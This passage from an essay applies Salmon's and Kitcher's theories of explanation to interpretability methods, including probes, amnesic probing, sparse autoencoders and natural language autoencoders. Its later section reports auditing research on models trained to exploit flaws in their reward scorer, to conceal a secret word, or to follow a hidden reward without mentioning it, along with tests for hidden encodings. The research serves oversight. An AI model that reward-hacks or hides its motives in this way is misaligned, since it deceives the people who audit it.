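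Flagpoles make a good example. Suppose a town has equal numbers of poles with heights of 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the sun is at an elevation where each shadow is 1.3764 times the height of its pole. To describe the heights and then the mechanism, we need three round numbers and the factor 1.3764. The shadows are 13.764, 27.528 and 41.292 metres long. If we describe these first, we use the factor to state the lengths and then need it again for the rule that turns shadows into heights. The description that starts with heights is shorter, so the rule correctly says that heights cause shadows. (With so few digits, the saving would be lost in the constant that the theory ignores, but a more precise factor would make it larger.)

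The example also shows how the rule can fail. Kitcher discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a tower whose builder chose its height to cast a shadow of a certain length. If all the town's builders wanted shadows of exactly 10, 20 or 30 metres, the shadow lengths would be round numbers and the heights would not. We would then infer from the rule that shadows cause heights. The postulate is false in this town because the builders chose the heights with the mechanism in mind, so the heights contain information about it.

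*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) assumes that $X$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause, which rules out cases like the barometer and the storm. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because this would require solving the halting problem. Researchers instead use substitutes such as MDL codes or file compressors, which give a length at least as great as the true one. If a compressor misses a pattern in one direction but not the other, the comparison can favor the wrong causal direction.

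So description length can provide evidence about causal direction, but only with assumptions about how causes and mechanisms relate. This gives Kitcher limited support, because he holds that the most economical systematisation makes it true that heights cause shadows. Under Janzing and Schölkopf's rule, the shorter description is only evidence of the causal direction and may be wrong, as it is in the town with the planned shadows.

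### Salmon's balloon

By 1990 Salmon thought the two accounts were compatible. He told a story about a friend on a jet waiting for take-off, who asked a boy holding a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy said backwards. The friend said forwards, and won a bet with a flight attendant when the balloon moved that way.

One explanation of why a helium balloon moves forward in an accelerating plane describes the forces. The rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air near it, so the air pressure becomes higher at the back than at the front. The balloon has less inertia than the air it displaces, so it moves forward, towards the thinner air. The other explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence, which says that acceleration has the same physical effects as a gravitational field. The plane's acceleration therefore acts like gravity pulling towards the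 back of the cabin, and the balloon moves forward because helium balloons rise against gravity.

Salmon regards both as good explanations. The one about forces shows how the event came about, and the one about equivalence shows that it is the same kind of event as a balloon rising in a garden. Which is better depends on the audience; Einstein's principle, for example, would not have helped the boy.

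Salmon uses Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text to explain how the two fit together. This text would contain everything relevant to why an event happened, from individual collisions to the most general laws. Nobody writes out the whole text, but people with different interests fill in different parts, and the parts are compatible.

The balloon example shows that one event can have both a causal and a unifying explanation. Salmon and Kitcher could accept both and still disagree on the deeper question of whether causal facts depend on how we systematise our beliefs. The example is also an easy case for combining the two, because both explanations cite the plane's acceleration, which does affect the balloon. Salmon's other main examples are similar, so none of them shows that a unifying argument can explain an event by citing something that made no difference to it.

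Quantum mechanics is a harder case for Salmon. Measurements on widely separated particles can give correlated results, and experiments have ruled out explanations in which ordinary local causes produce the correlation. These results follow from a few general principles of the theory, which unify them with a vast range of other phenomena, but the theory doesn't provide the kind of mechanism that Salmon wanted. In 1984 he concluded that quantum mechanics did not explain the correlations, but six years later he said that it explained them in one sense and not in another.

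## Whether a short summary explains what the model does not use

Salmon and Kitcher argued about examples involving salt, storms and billiard balls, and similar cases arise inside neural networks. Their examples help show what goes wrong when someone explains a network's behaviour by citing accurate information that plays no causal role in it.

### Salt, barometers and chalk in a network

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a small network to classify whether two strings, each starting with *a* or *b*, had the same first letter. In one version of the data, they inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the right answer, but a probe could still detect it from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance.

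If the network ignores the *c*, the *c* does not explain its correct answers. A summary that reports the *c* is still accurate, because the network does answer correctly on many strings that contain one. Similarly, salt that has had a hex put on it dissolves in water, but the hex does not explain why.

In another version, the researchers put a *c* in both strings whenever the first letters matched. The *c* then predicts the right answer perfectly, so the network could solve the task by looking for it or by comparing the first letters. If the network compares the first letters, a match leads to both the *c* and the answer, but changing the network's record of the *c* would not change the answer. A probe can read the *c* in either case, so probing can't show which method the network uses.

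Language models can carry information without using it, much as the ball carries chalk across the table. In GPT-2 and similar models, each layer adds its results to the activation it receives, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Information can therefore pass through the whole network without any later layer reading it. Information that doesn't affect the next word may still affect a later one, just as the chalk explains a smear on the cushion but not the ball's path, so we have to specify which output we mean when we call a feature idle.

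### Where the comparison breaks down

The classical examples are about explaining events, such as a storm. An activation summary is usually meant to explain the activation itself, so the closest classical case is the flagpole. An SAE's decoder derives the activation from a code computed from that activation, which is like deriving a flagpole's height from the shadow it casts.

A defender of SAEs can answer that the code lists the activation's parts, and that describing something's parts often explains it. This works if the network built the activation from those parts or handles them separately. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either, because a dictionary entry can merge two concepts that the network treats differently.

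Ayonrinde and colleagues note that we can interpret an SAE feature either as a result of the model's input or as a cause of its output. An idle feature still has causes, since earlier layers computed it from the input. On Salmon's account, those causes could explain why an activation contains the feature, even though the feature explains nothing about the output. A summary that only describes the activation doesn't explain why the feature is there.

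The comparison with Kitcher also needs care. He wanted a few patterns of argument that yield many conclusions, so a short code for a single activation isn't unification in his sense. A dictionary shared by billions of activations comes much closer, because the same argument applies to all of them:

1. Every activation is approximately a sum of a few dictionary directions.
2. In this activation, these directions are active with these strengths.
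3. So the activation is approximately this vector.

The pattern is stringent because it allows only a few directions at once. If an SAE could use all 25,000 at once, it could typically produce any list of 768 numbers, and the pattern would rule out almost nothing.

However, we get the strengths in step 2 by running the encoder on the activation we want to derive. Mendel's pattern starts from the parents' alleles, which we can know before seeing the offspring. A dictionary would be more like Mendel's theory if we could derive the strengths from the input text, for example, if we knew that one entry becomes active whenever the text mentions a Texan city. Researchers attempt this when they label dictionary entries, so much of the unification comes from the labels.

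Kitcher also wanted to systematise everything that scientists accept. For a network, this includes its outputs and what happens when someone changes its internal states. On his account, a systematisation that yields these facts as well as the activations is better, other things being equal, than one that yields only the activations. So his account, applied to everything known about a network, gives little support to a summary that keeps only information the network does not use.

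Causal abstraction draws more on Woodward than on Salmon. Most numbers in one layer of a network affect many numbers in the next, so a mark in Salmon's sense would spread almost everywhere, and tracing it wouldn't show what matters for a given answer. Causal abstraction instead tests how a particular output would change if a particular variable had a different value. Its variables can also be spread across many neurons, in which case there may be no single process to trace.

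The last difference makes experiments harder on networks than on billiard balls. We can wipe chalk off a ball without changing its momentum. To remove a property from an activation, researchers first have to find where the network stores it, and they may remove something else along with it.

### Information the task did not require

Ravichander and her colleagues also tested networks on real sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they trained networks on about 70,000 pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense. For comparison, they trained others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past tense from present.

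Mixed training data barely improved the probe's accuracy. In one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers got similar results for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which were taken from a separate system that had already learned a lot about grammar. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after mixed training. Both figures are still above chance, so these networks also picked up some information about tense that their task did not require.

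The experiment shows that a network can hold information that its training task did not require. The researchers did not remove tense from the trained networks to see whether their answers changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks used that information.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried removal on BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. For a property such as part of speech, their method works like this:

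1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation $h$.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. If these are the rows of a matrix $W$, the new activation is $h - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}Wh$.
3. Repeat until a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Give the remaining activation to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

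Removing anything from an activation can make BERT perform worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. If this lowers performance as much as removing the property does, they have no evidence that BERT uses the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
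| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The probe for the start of a phrase beat guessing by 26 points, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. The probe for types of name (person, place and so on) beat guessing by only 7 points, yet removing that information lowered accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

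The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions would leave BERT with hardly any information. When the researchers gave BERT the correct grammatical relations again and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

These tests were easy for BERT because its input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, BERT's accuracy on the phrase data was about 58% before anything was removed. Removing phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT apparently makes a little use of phrase boundaries when predicting a masked word, but none that this test could detect when the word is in its input.

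The effect of removing information also depends on the layer. The removals above were all at the last layer, just before BERT picks a word. When the researchers removed information about phrase boundaries at earlier layers, with the word hidden, the damage was greatest at layers 5 to 7. BERT may use this information in its middle layers and then carry it forward with little further use. Removing part of speech, again with the word hidden, did most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers, so someone who relied on probes would miss its early importance.

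### What removal can miss

The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues left the word unmasked and removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers often recovered it. Probes on those later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. So if removing a property has no effect, the network may have recovered it from the information that was left.

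Removal can also take out more than necessary. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the 2020 method with two more precise ones. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average activations of different classes. LEACE removes all linear information about a property while changing the activation as little as possible. For a property with two values, mean projection needs to remove only one direction, whereas the 2020 method removed 22 or more.

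In two of the paper's three cases, random removal hurt the model more than the 2020 method did, which would normally count as no evidence that the model uses the property. Neither newer method hurt the model less than random removal in any of the three cases. A conclusion that a model ignores a property can therefore result from the choice of removal method. The newer methods also did less unintended damage, since models recovered better when researchers gave them the correct labels again.

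This strengthens the case for separate tests of whether information can be read from a model and whether the model uses it, but it makes individual conclusions from 2020 less certain. The phrase-boundary result is one of the more reliable ones, because the researchers removed few directions and removing random directions did almost no harm.

### How cheaply a probe can read something

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov brought description length into this debate in 2020, when they proposed judging a probe by the number of bits needed to send both the probe and the labels it predicts. Hewitt and Liang had shown in 2019 that probes can score well even on meaningless labels, partly by memorising which word has which label. Including the probe in the description length penalises this memorisation, which accuracy alone doesn't do.

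Suppose 10,000 words are labelled as nouns or not nouns, half of each. Sending the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. If the receiver has the activations and a probe that is right 90% of the time, each label takes about 0.47 bits, or about 4,700 bits in total, plus the bits needed to send the probe. A probe that has memorised the labels leaves fewer errors to correct but takes many more bits to send.

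A short description length shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. In a network with activation $(u, v)$ and output $v$, a tiny probe that looks at one number can read the sign of $u$, and a probe of the same size can read the sign of $v$. The two description lengths are equal, although only $v$ affects the output.

### Selective features with weak effects

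SAE features can have the same problem as properties found by a probe. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every test prompt, by 3.73 on average.

Munigety trained an SAE on the activations at the end of these prompts and found 15 entries that each responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Suppressing one lowered the score difference for its name by only about 0.7, and suppressing all 15 left the model correct on 98% of prompts, even though the entries looked like the model's record of its answer. The more selective entries tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56).

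These entries have some causal effect, because suppressing them changed the scores in the expected direction. The 98% figure leaves open whether the model relies mostly on something else that correlates with these entries, or has other copies of the answer that it can use when these entries are suppressed. GPT-2 is known to have backup components for this task. The evidence comes from one researcher's preprint about one task in a small model, and a correlation across so few features is fragile.

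Munigety also changed the wording of the prompts and used names that were not in the training data. The entries often still became active when expected, but their effects on the output weakened substantially. A feature that only correlates with an answer can still predict it, so it may be worth monitoring. But the fact that it still responds to new inputs doesn't show that the model still uses it, or that suppressing it would prevent the answer.

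### Counting errors in what probes can read

A defender of the compression standard can accept all this evidence and argue that the problem is the distortion measure. With a better measure than squared error, short and accurate summaries might automatically leave out information the model does not use.

One option is to preserve whatever probes can read. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs this way. Suppose $X$ is a table with one activation in each of its $n$ rows, and $y$ is a list of values that we want to predict from them. The best linear probe, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, predicts $K_X y$, where

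$$K_X = X\big(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

If $\hat X$ contains the reconstructed activations, the error is $\lVert K_X - K_{\hat X}\rVert^2$. This measures how much the best probes' predictions change when we retrain the probes on $\hat X$. Deshpande trains SAEs to minimise this error together with ordinary reconstruction error.

The new error still rewards idle information, though less heavily. If a direction has variance $s$, leaving it out costs $s$ under squared error but only

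$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\right)^2$$

under Deshpande's measure, which can never exceed 1. In the network with activation $(u,v)$, the variances are 9 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, omitting the idle $u$ costs 0.81 and omitting $v$ costs 0.25. So a summary with room for one number should still keep $u$. Deshpande proves that this ordering never changes if all possible prediction targets count equally and the only limit is the number of directions.

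Researchers can change the ordering by giving some targets more weight. Here $v$ ranks above $u$ if its target counts more than 3.24 times as much as that of $u$. In an artificial test, weighting a chosen group of targets reduced the error on new targets of the same kind by 25% compared with ordinary training. But someone has to decide which targets matter, because the description length doesn't determine this.

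The new error alone would allow a more serious mistake. Suppose a summary rebuilds every activation $(u,v)$ perfectly except that it swaps the two numbers. A new probe can learn the swap, so its predictions are as good as before and the new error is zero. But the network's remaining layers still use the second number, which is now $u$, so the output is wrong. Deshpande keeps ordinary reconstruction error in the training to prevent this.

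He tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three pairs of SAEs. At almost the same reconstruction error, his SAEs had 10.6% to 11.4% less probe error than ordinary ones. Replacing GPT-2's activations with his SAEs' reconstructions also changed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less. But when GPT-2 had to choose between two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with his SAEs than with ordinary ones. So preserving more readable information didn't reliably preserve the information this task depends on, and average performance on text didn't reveal the loss.

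### Counting errors in the output

The stronger reply is to measure error in the model's output, so that the best one-number summary keeps $v$. Braun and colleagues built SAEs on this principle in 2024. During training, they replace GPT-2's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and compare the new output distribution $\hat y$ with the original $y$. They minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

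where KL measures the difference between the distributions, $z$ contains the strengths of the active entries and $\phi$ controls the penalty on them. The activation itself does not have to match. They also tried a version that additionally matches the activations in all later layers.

Their comparison at layer 6 of GPT-2 small used SAEs that degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts. The table adds the number of bits each code needs, using Ayonrinde and colleagues' upper bound and assuming 7 bits for each strength.

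| What training preserves | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 1,504 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 589 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 768 |

If we care about the output, more than half of the ordinary SAE's bits are unnecessary. The SAE trained on outputs and later activations seems to save part of them by dropping information the model does not use. It reproduced layer 10's highest-variance direction almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) at the first position, where that direction is very large, but poorly (0.262) at the later positions, where the model barely uses it.

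This is good evidence that a well-chosen distortion measure can remove much of the content that the model does not use. In automated tests, the features of the SAE trained on outputs and later activations were at least as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

The SAE trained only on outputs produced reconstructions in layer 6 that were, on average, less than a third as long as the original activations at positions after the first. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, which hides much of this error. In later layers, the activations also differed from the originals much more than with an ordinary SAE, so the model may have been reaching similar outputs through different computations. When Braun and colleagues retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, they got quite different features. Many dictionaries apparently give the same outputs, and they can't all be the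 list of parts that GPT-2 uses.

Matching later activations made the features consistent between runs and kept the computation closer to its usual path. But it required more active entries than matching outputs alone, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. Later layers can also contain information the model does not use, and this training rewards the SAE for preserving it.

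### The barometer survives

Measuring error in the output excludes explanations like hexed salt, because a feature unrelated to the output can't improve the predictions, but it doesn't exclude explanations like the barometer. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, that are equal on every ordinary input. The network copies $p$ to its output and does not use $q$.

A summary needs only one bit, and the decoder can rebuild both numbers from it. The encoder could get this bit from $p$ or from $q$. Either way, the reconstruction is perfect, the output is always right and the code has the same length. In the scheme for sending activations to a friend, the encoder's length doesn't count, so even a difference in encoder length wouldn't help us choose between the two.

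Now change $q$ from 0 to 1 and leave $p$ at 0. The output stays 0. If we explain the output using the bit taken from $q$, we wrongly predict 1, whereas using the bit taken from $p$ correctly predicts 0. Two summaries can therefore be equally short and match the network on all ordinary inputs, but give opposite predictions about an intervention.

If $p$ and $q$ differ on 1% of ordinary inputs, the summary that uses $q$ will have slightly more output error. But real SAEs always lose some accuracy, so both summaries would pass with a tolerance of 1%. A researcher could look for more inputs on which $p$ and $q$ differ, but an intervention creates the difference directly.

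In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether Braun's SAEs support this kind of intervention. For example, GPT-2 stores the facts that Toronto is in Canada and in North America. If it represents a city's country and continent separately, replacing Toronto's country representation with Tokyo's should make the model answer "Japan" when asked for Toronto's country, but still "North America" when asked for its continent.

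They used 40 cities, selecting which features to replace by training on some pairs of cities and testing on others. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the country and one for keeping the continent. Leaving the activation alone would score a little over 50, because it keeps every continent but changes hardly any countries. At layer 5, the raw neurons scored 73 and directions found by DAS scored 94. The best SAE trained on activations scored 70, and both of Braun's SAEs scored 44.

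These low scores partly reflect poor reconstruction. At layer 1, one of Braun's SAEs lost almost all of the model's knowledge about cities before any swap, even though it was trained on outputs. Good average performance on web text evidently didn't ensure that this small set of facts was preserved. At layer 5, the model still answered between 61% and 84% of the questions correctly with Braun's reconstructions, so lost knowledge explains less of the low scores there. The features also separated the two facts poorly. Swapping the chosen country features changed the country 66% of the time, but left the continent unchanged only 22% of the time.

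As on the MIB benchmark, the neurons are a fairer comparison than DAS, and they also did better than Braun's SAEs. The test covers two related facts in one small model, but it shows that an SAE trained to preserve outputs can fail when researchers change its features separately.

### Whether the reply is a defence or a concession

Changing the distortion measure answers the simplest objection, that description length prefers $u$ to $v$, and Braun's SAEs show that the change has practical benefits.

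But to measure the output error of a reconstruction, researchers must put it into the network and run the remaining layers. This is an intervention, as Ayonrinde and colleagues recognise when they describe the procedure, though a mild one because it replaces each activation with an approximation of itself. An interchange intervention goes further by combining values from different inputs, so it can separate variables that normally change together.

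The compression standard could take this further step too. Instead of compressing activations, we could compress the results of many interventions, and choose the hypothesis that minimises

$$L(H) + L(\text{outputs under interventions} \mid H).$$

In the network with $p$ and $q$, the hypothesis that the output copies $q$ would then need corrections whenever we changed $q$ alone, while the equally short hypothesis that it copies $p$ would need none. Kitcher could welcome this version, since it also systematises the results of experiments.

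Description length is still useful here because it can favour a general algorithm over one with a special exception for every failed swap. But it can do this for the network's behaviour only because the interventions have supplied causal facts to compress. Defending minimum description length in this way therefore preserves it as a way to choose between hypotheses, but means giving up the claim that a short, accurate summary of an activation is enough to explain what the model does.

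## Text summaries of activations judged by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) summarises an activation in English using two language models. The verbalizer turns the activation into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented the method and applied it to models as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

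NLAs are the clearest current test of whether a good summary of an activation explains anything. Their output reads like an explanation, but the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. "Description" is a more neutral word for the text, since it is disputed whether the text explains anything.

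### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, the model that researchers want to understand. A language model first turns each input token into a vector. Researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, and they replace the vector of a placeholder token in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

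If $h$ is an activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through the words it samples. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of the same activation, scored each by its reconstruction error, and trained the verbalizer to make the descriptions with lower error more likely.

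This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable in two ways. The first is a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there as it predicted the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to recover the activation from that summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose.

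The second is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. With both, training on reconstruction raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

By the compression standard, this is a good result. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, has 3,584 numbers, which take about 25,000 bits at 7 bits each. A description of 150 tokens takes at most about 2,600 bits, and NLAs for this model reach an FVE of about 0.75. As with the GPT-2 SAE, the comparison makes the summary look better than it is, because the summary loses a quarter of the variance. The comparison also leaves out the reconstructor's billions of weights, although a sender would have to transmit them only once.

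### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from context. The descriptions revealed this information more often as training went on, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original input would also do well on these tests, so the results don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the input would miss.

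Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could come to encode information in word choice or word order that no human reader would notice. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly.

Some of the most useful results came from auditing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about Russian.

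In another test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic, the auditor, which had no access to the training data that produced this motive, identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the secretly trained model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA draws out what the target model knows. That is useful to an auditor whether the knowledge comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation contained.

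Researchers outside Anthropic have also had some success with NLAs. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and gave the difference to an NLA. For most of the models, the NLA's description revealed the word.

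### Editing the text to steer the model

These tests show that descriptions contain information about activations. To find out whether the model uses what they describe, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions and used the edits to change the model's behaviour.

They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$, took the difference $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

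$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When it was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some completions were odd.

The second experiment avoids the worry that adding a "mouse" direction might make any model write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of a token at the end of the formula, then steered with the resulting vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The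 edit did not specify which number to write, so steering did not simply promote a word from the edited text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and that the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

### False claims about the input

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false claims about the input, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. False claims usually fit the subject of the text, and claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about finer details.

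The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, though one might expect it to fall, since false claims shouldn't help to rebuild the activation. To test whether they help, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results varied so much between texts that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

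In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. As the FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the input, but they also contained more unsupported claims and more badly written passages. By the end of training, the input did not support, or contradicted, between 78% and 84% of their claims. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released, the range was 76% to 93%. Neither study found that better reconstruction reduced false claims, though one found a flat rate and the other a rising one, possibly because they used different models and automated judges.

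### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this from the way NLAs are scored. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs a description that identifies it (distinguishes it from other activations), but the description doesn't have to characterise it (say what it does in the model).

Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish these versions because they imply different effects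 of altering the state.

Their main example returns to the question about Dallas, where an internal state representing Texas led Haiku 3.5 to answer "Austin". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" refer to Texas. The first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but a reader given only the second would not learn why the model was representing Texas. If a reconstructor recovers only the reference to Texas, both phrases get the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would give slightly different reconstructions.

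They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. If words that point to the right region of activation space improve reconstruction, then a false claim about the right subject should help more than a false claim about the wrong one, and it did. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

Saying what a state does may sometimes be the best way to identify it. For example, a plan to end a line with "rabbit" differs from a plan to end it with "mouse" mainly in what the model will write, and changing the word in the description did move the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that any other word that pointed to the same region would have scored equally well, even if it described the state wrongly. Their argument shows that a high score is not enough to establish a claim about what a state does, but not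 that such claims are usually false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured a similar gap using a released NLA and activations from 40 conversations. He used the reconstructor to test which of two descriptions gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. When the alternative described an activation from another conversation, the right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one claim made false, the original did so only 60.2% of the time, on a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true, which is generous given how often NLAs confabulate. He also changed only facts that anyone could check in the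 conversation, so the experiment did not cover claims about the model's own processing.

### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction favors true claims, it should correct an NLA that starts out making false ones. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the same code and data. One had a normal warm start. For the other, the researchers told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each NLA's claims about 1,000 new texts. The two NLAs reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their claims were.

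| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training on reconstruction, the two NLAs had almost the same FVE, but more than 99% of the second NLA's claims were still false. The training also made the normal NLA's claims less truthful. An auditor who saw only the final scores of 0.70 and 0.68 would have no reason to trust one NLA more than the other.

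The same training quickly removed text that carried no information. In another run, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but dropped it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, probably because a fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims can survive training because they vary with the input.

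The false summaries contained some truth, which may account for some of the result. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final passage of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor might also have learned which falsehoods go with which kinds of text. The experiment used a fairly small model and little data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes many more true claims. But that NLA has a lower FVE, so comparing FVE across models would not show which descriptions are more truthful either.

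Given these results, the paraphrase tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against false statements that serve as signals. A paraphrase keeps a claim's meaning, so if the reconstructor has learned to treat a false claim about one king as a sign that the text concerns his dynasty, it can treat a paraphrase of that claim the same way.

### A blind spot in squared error

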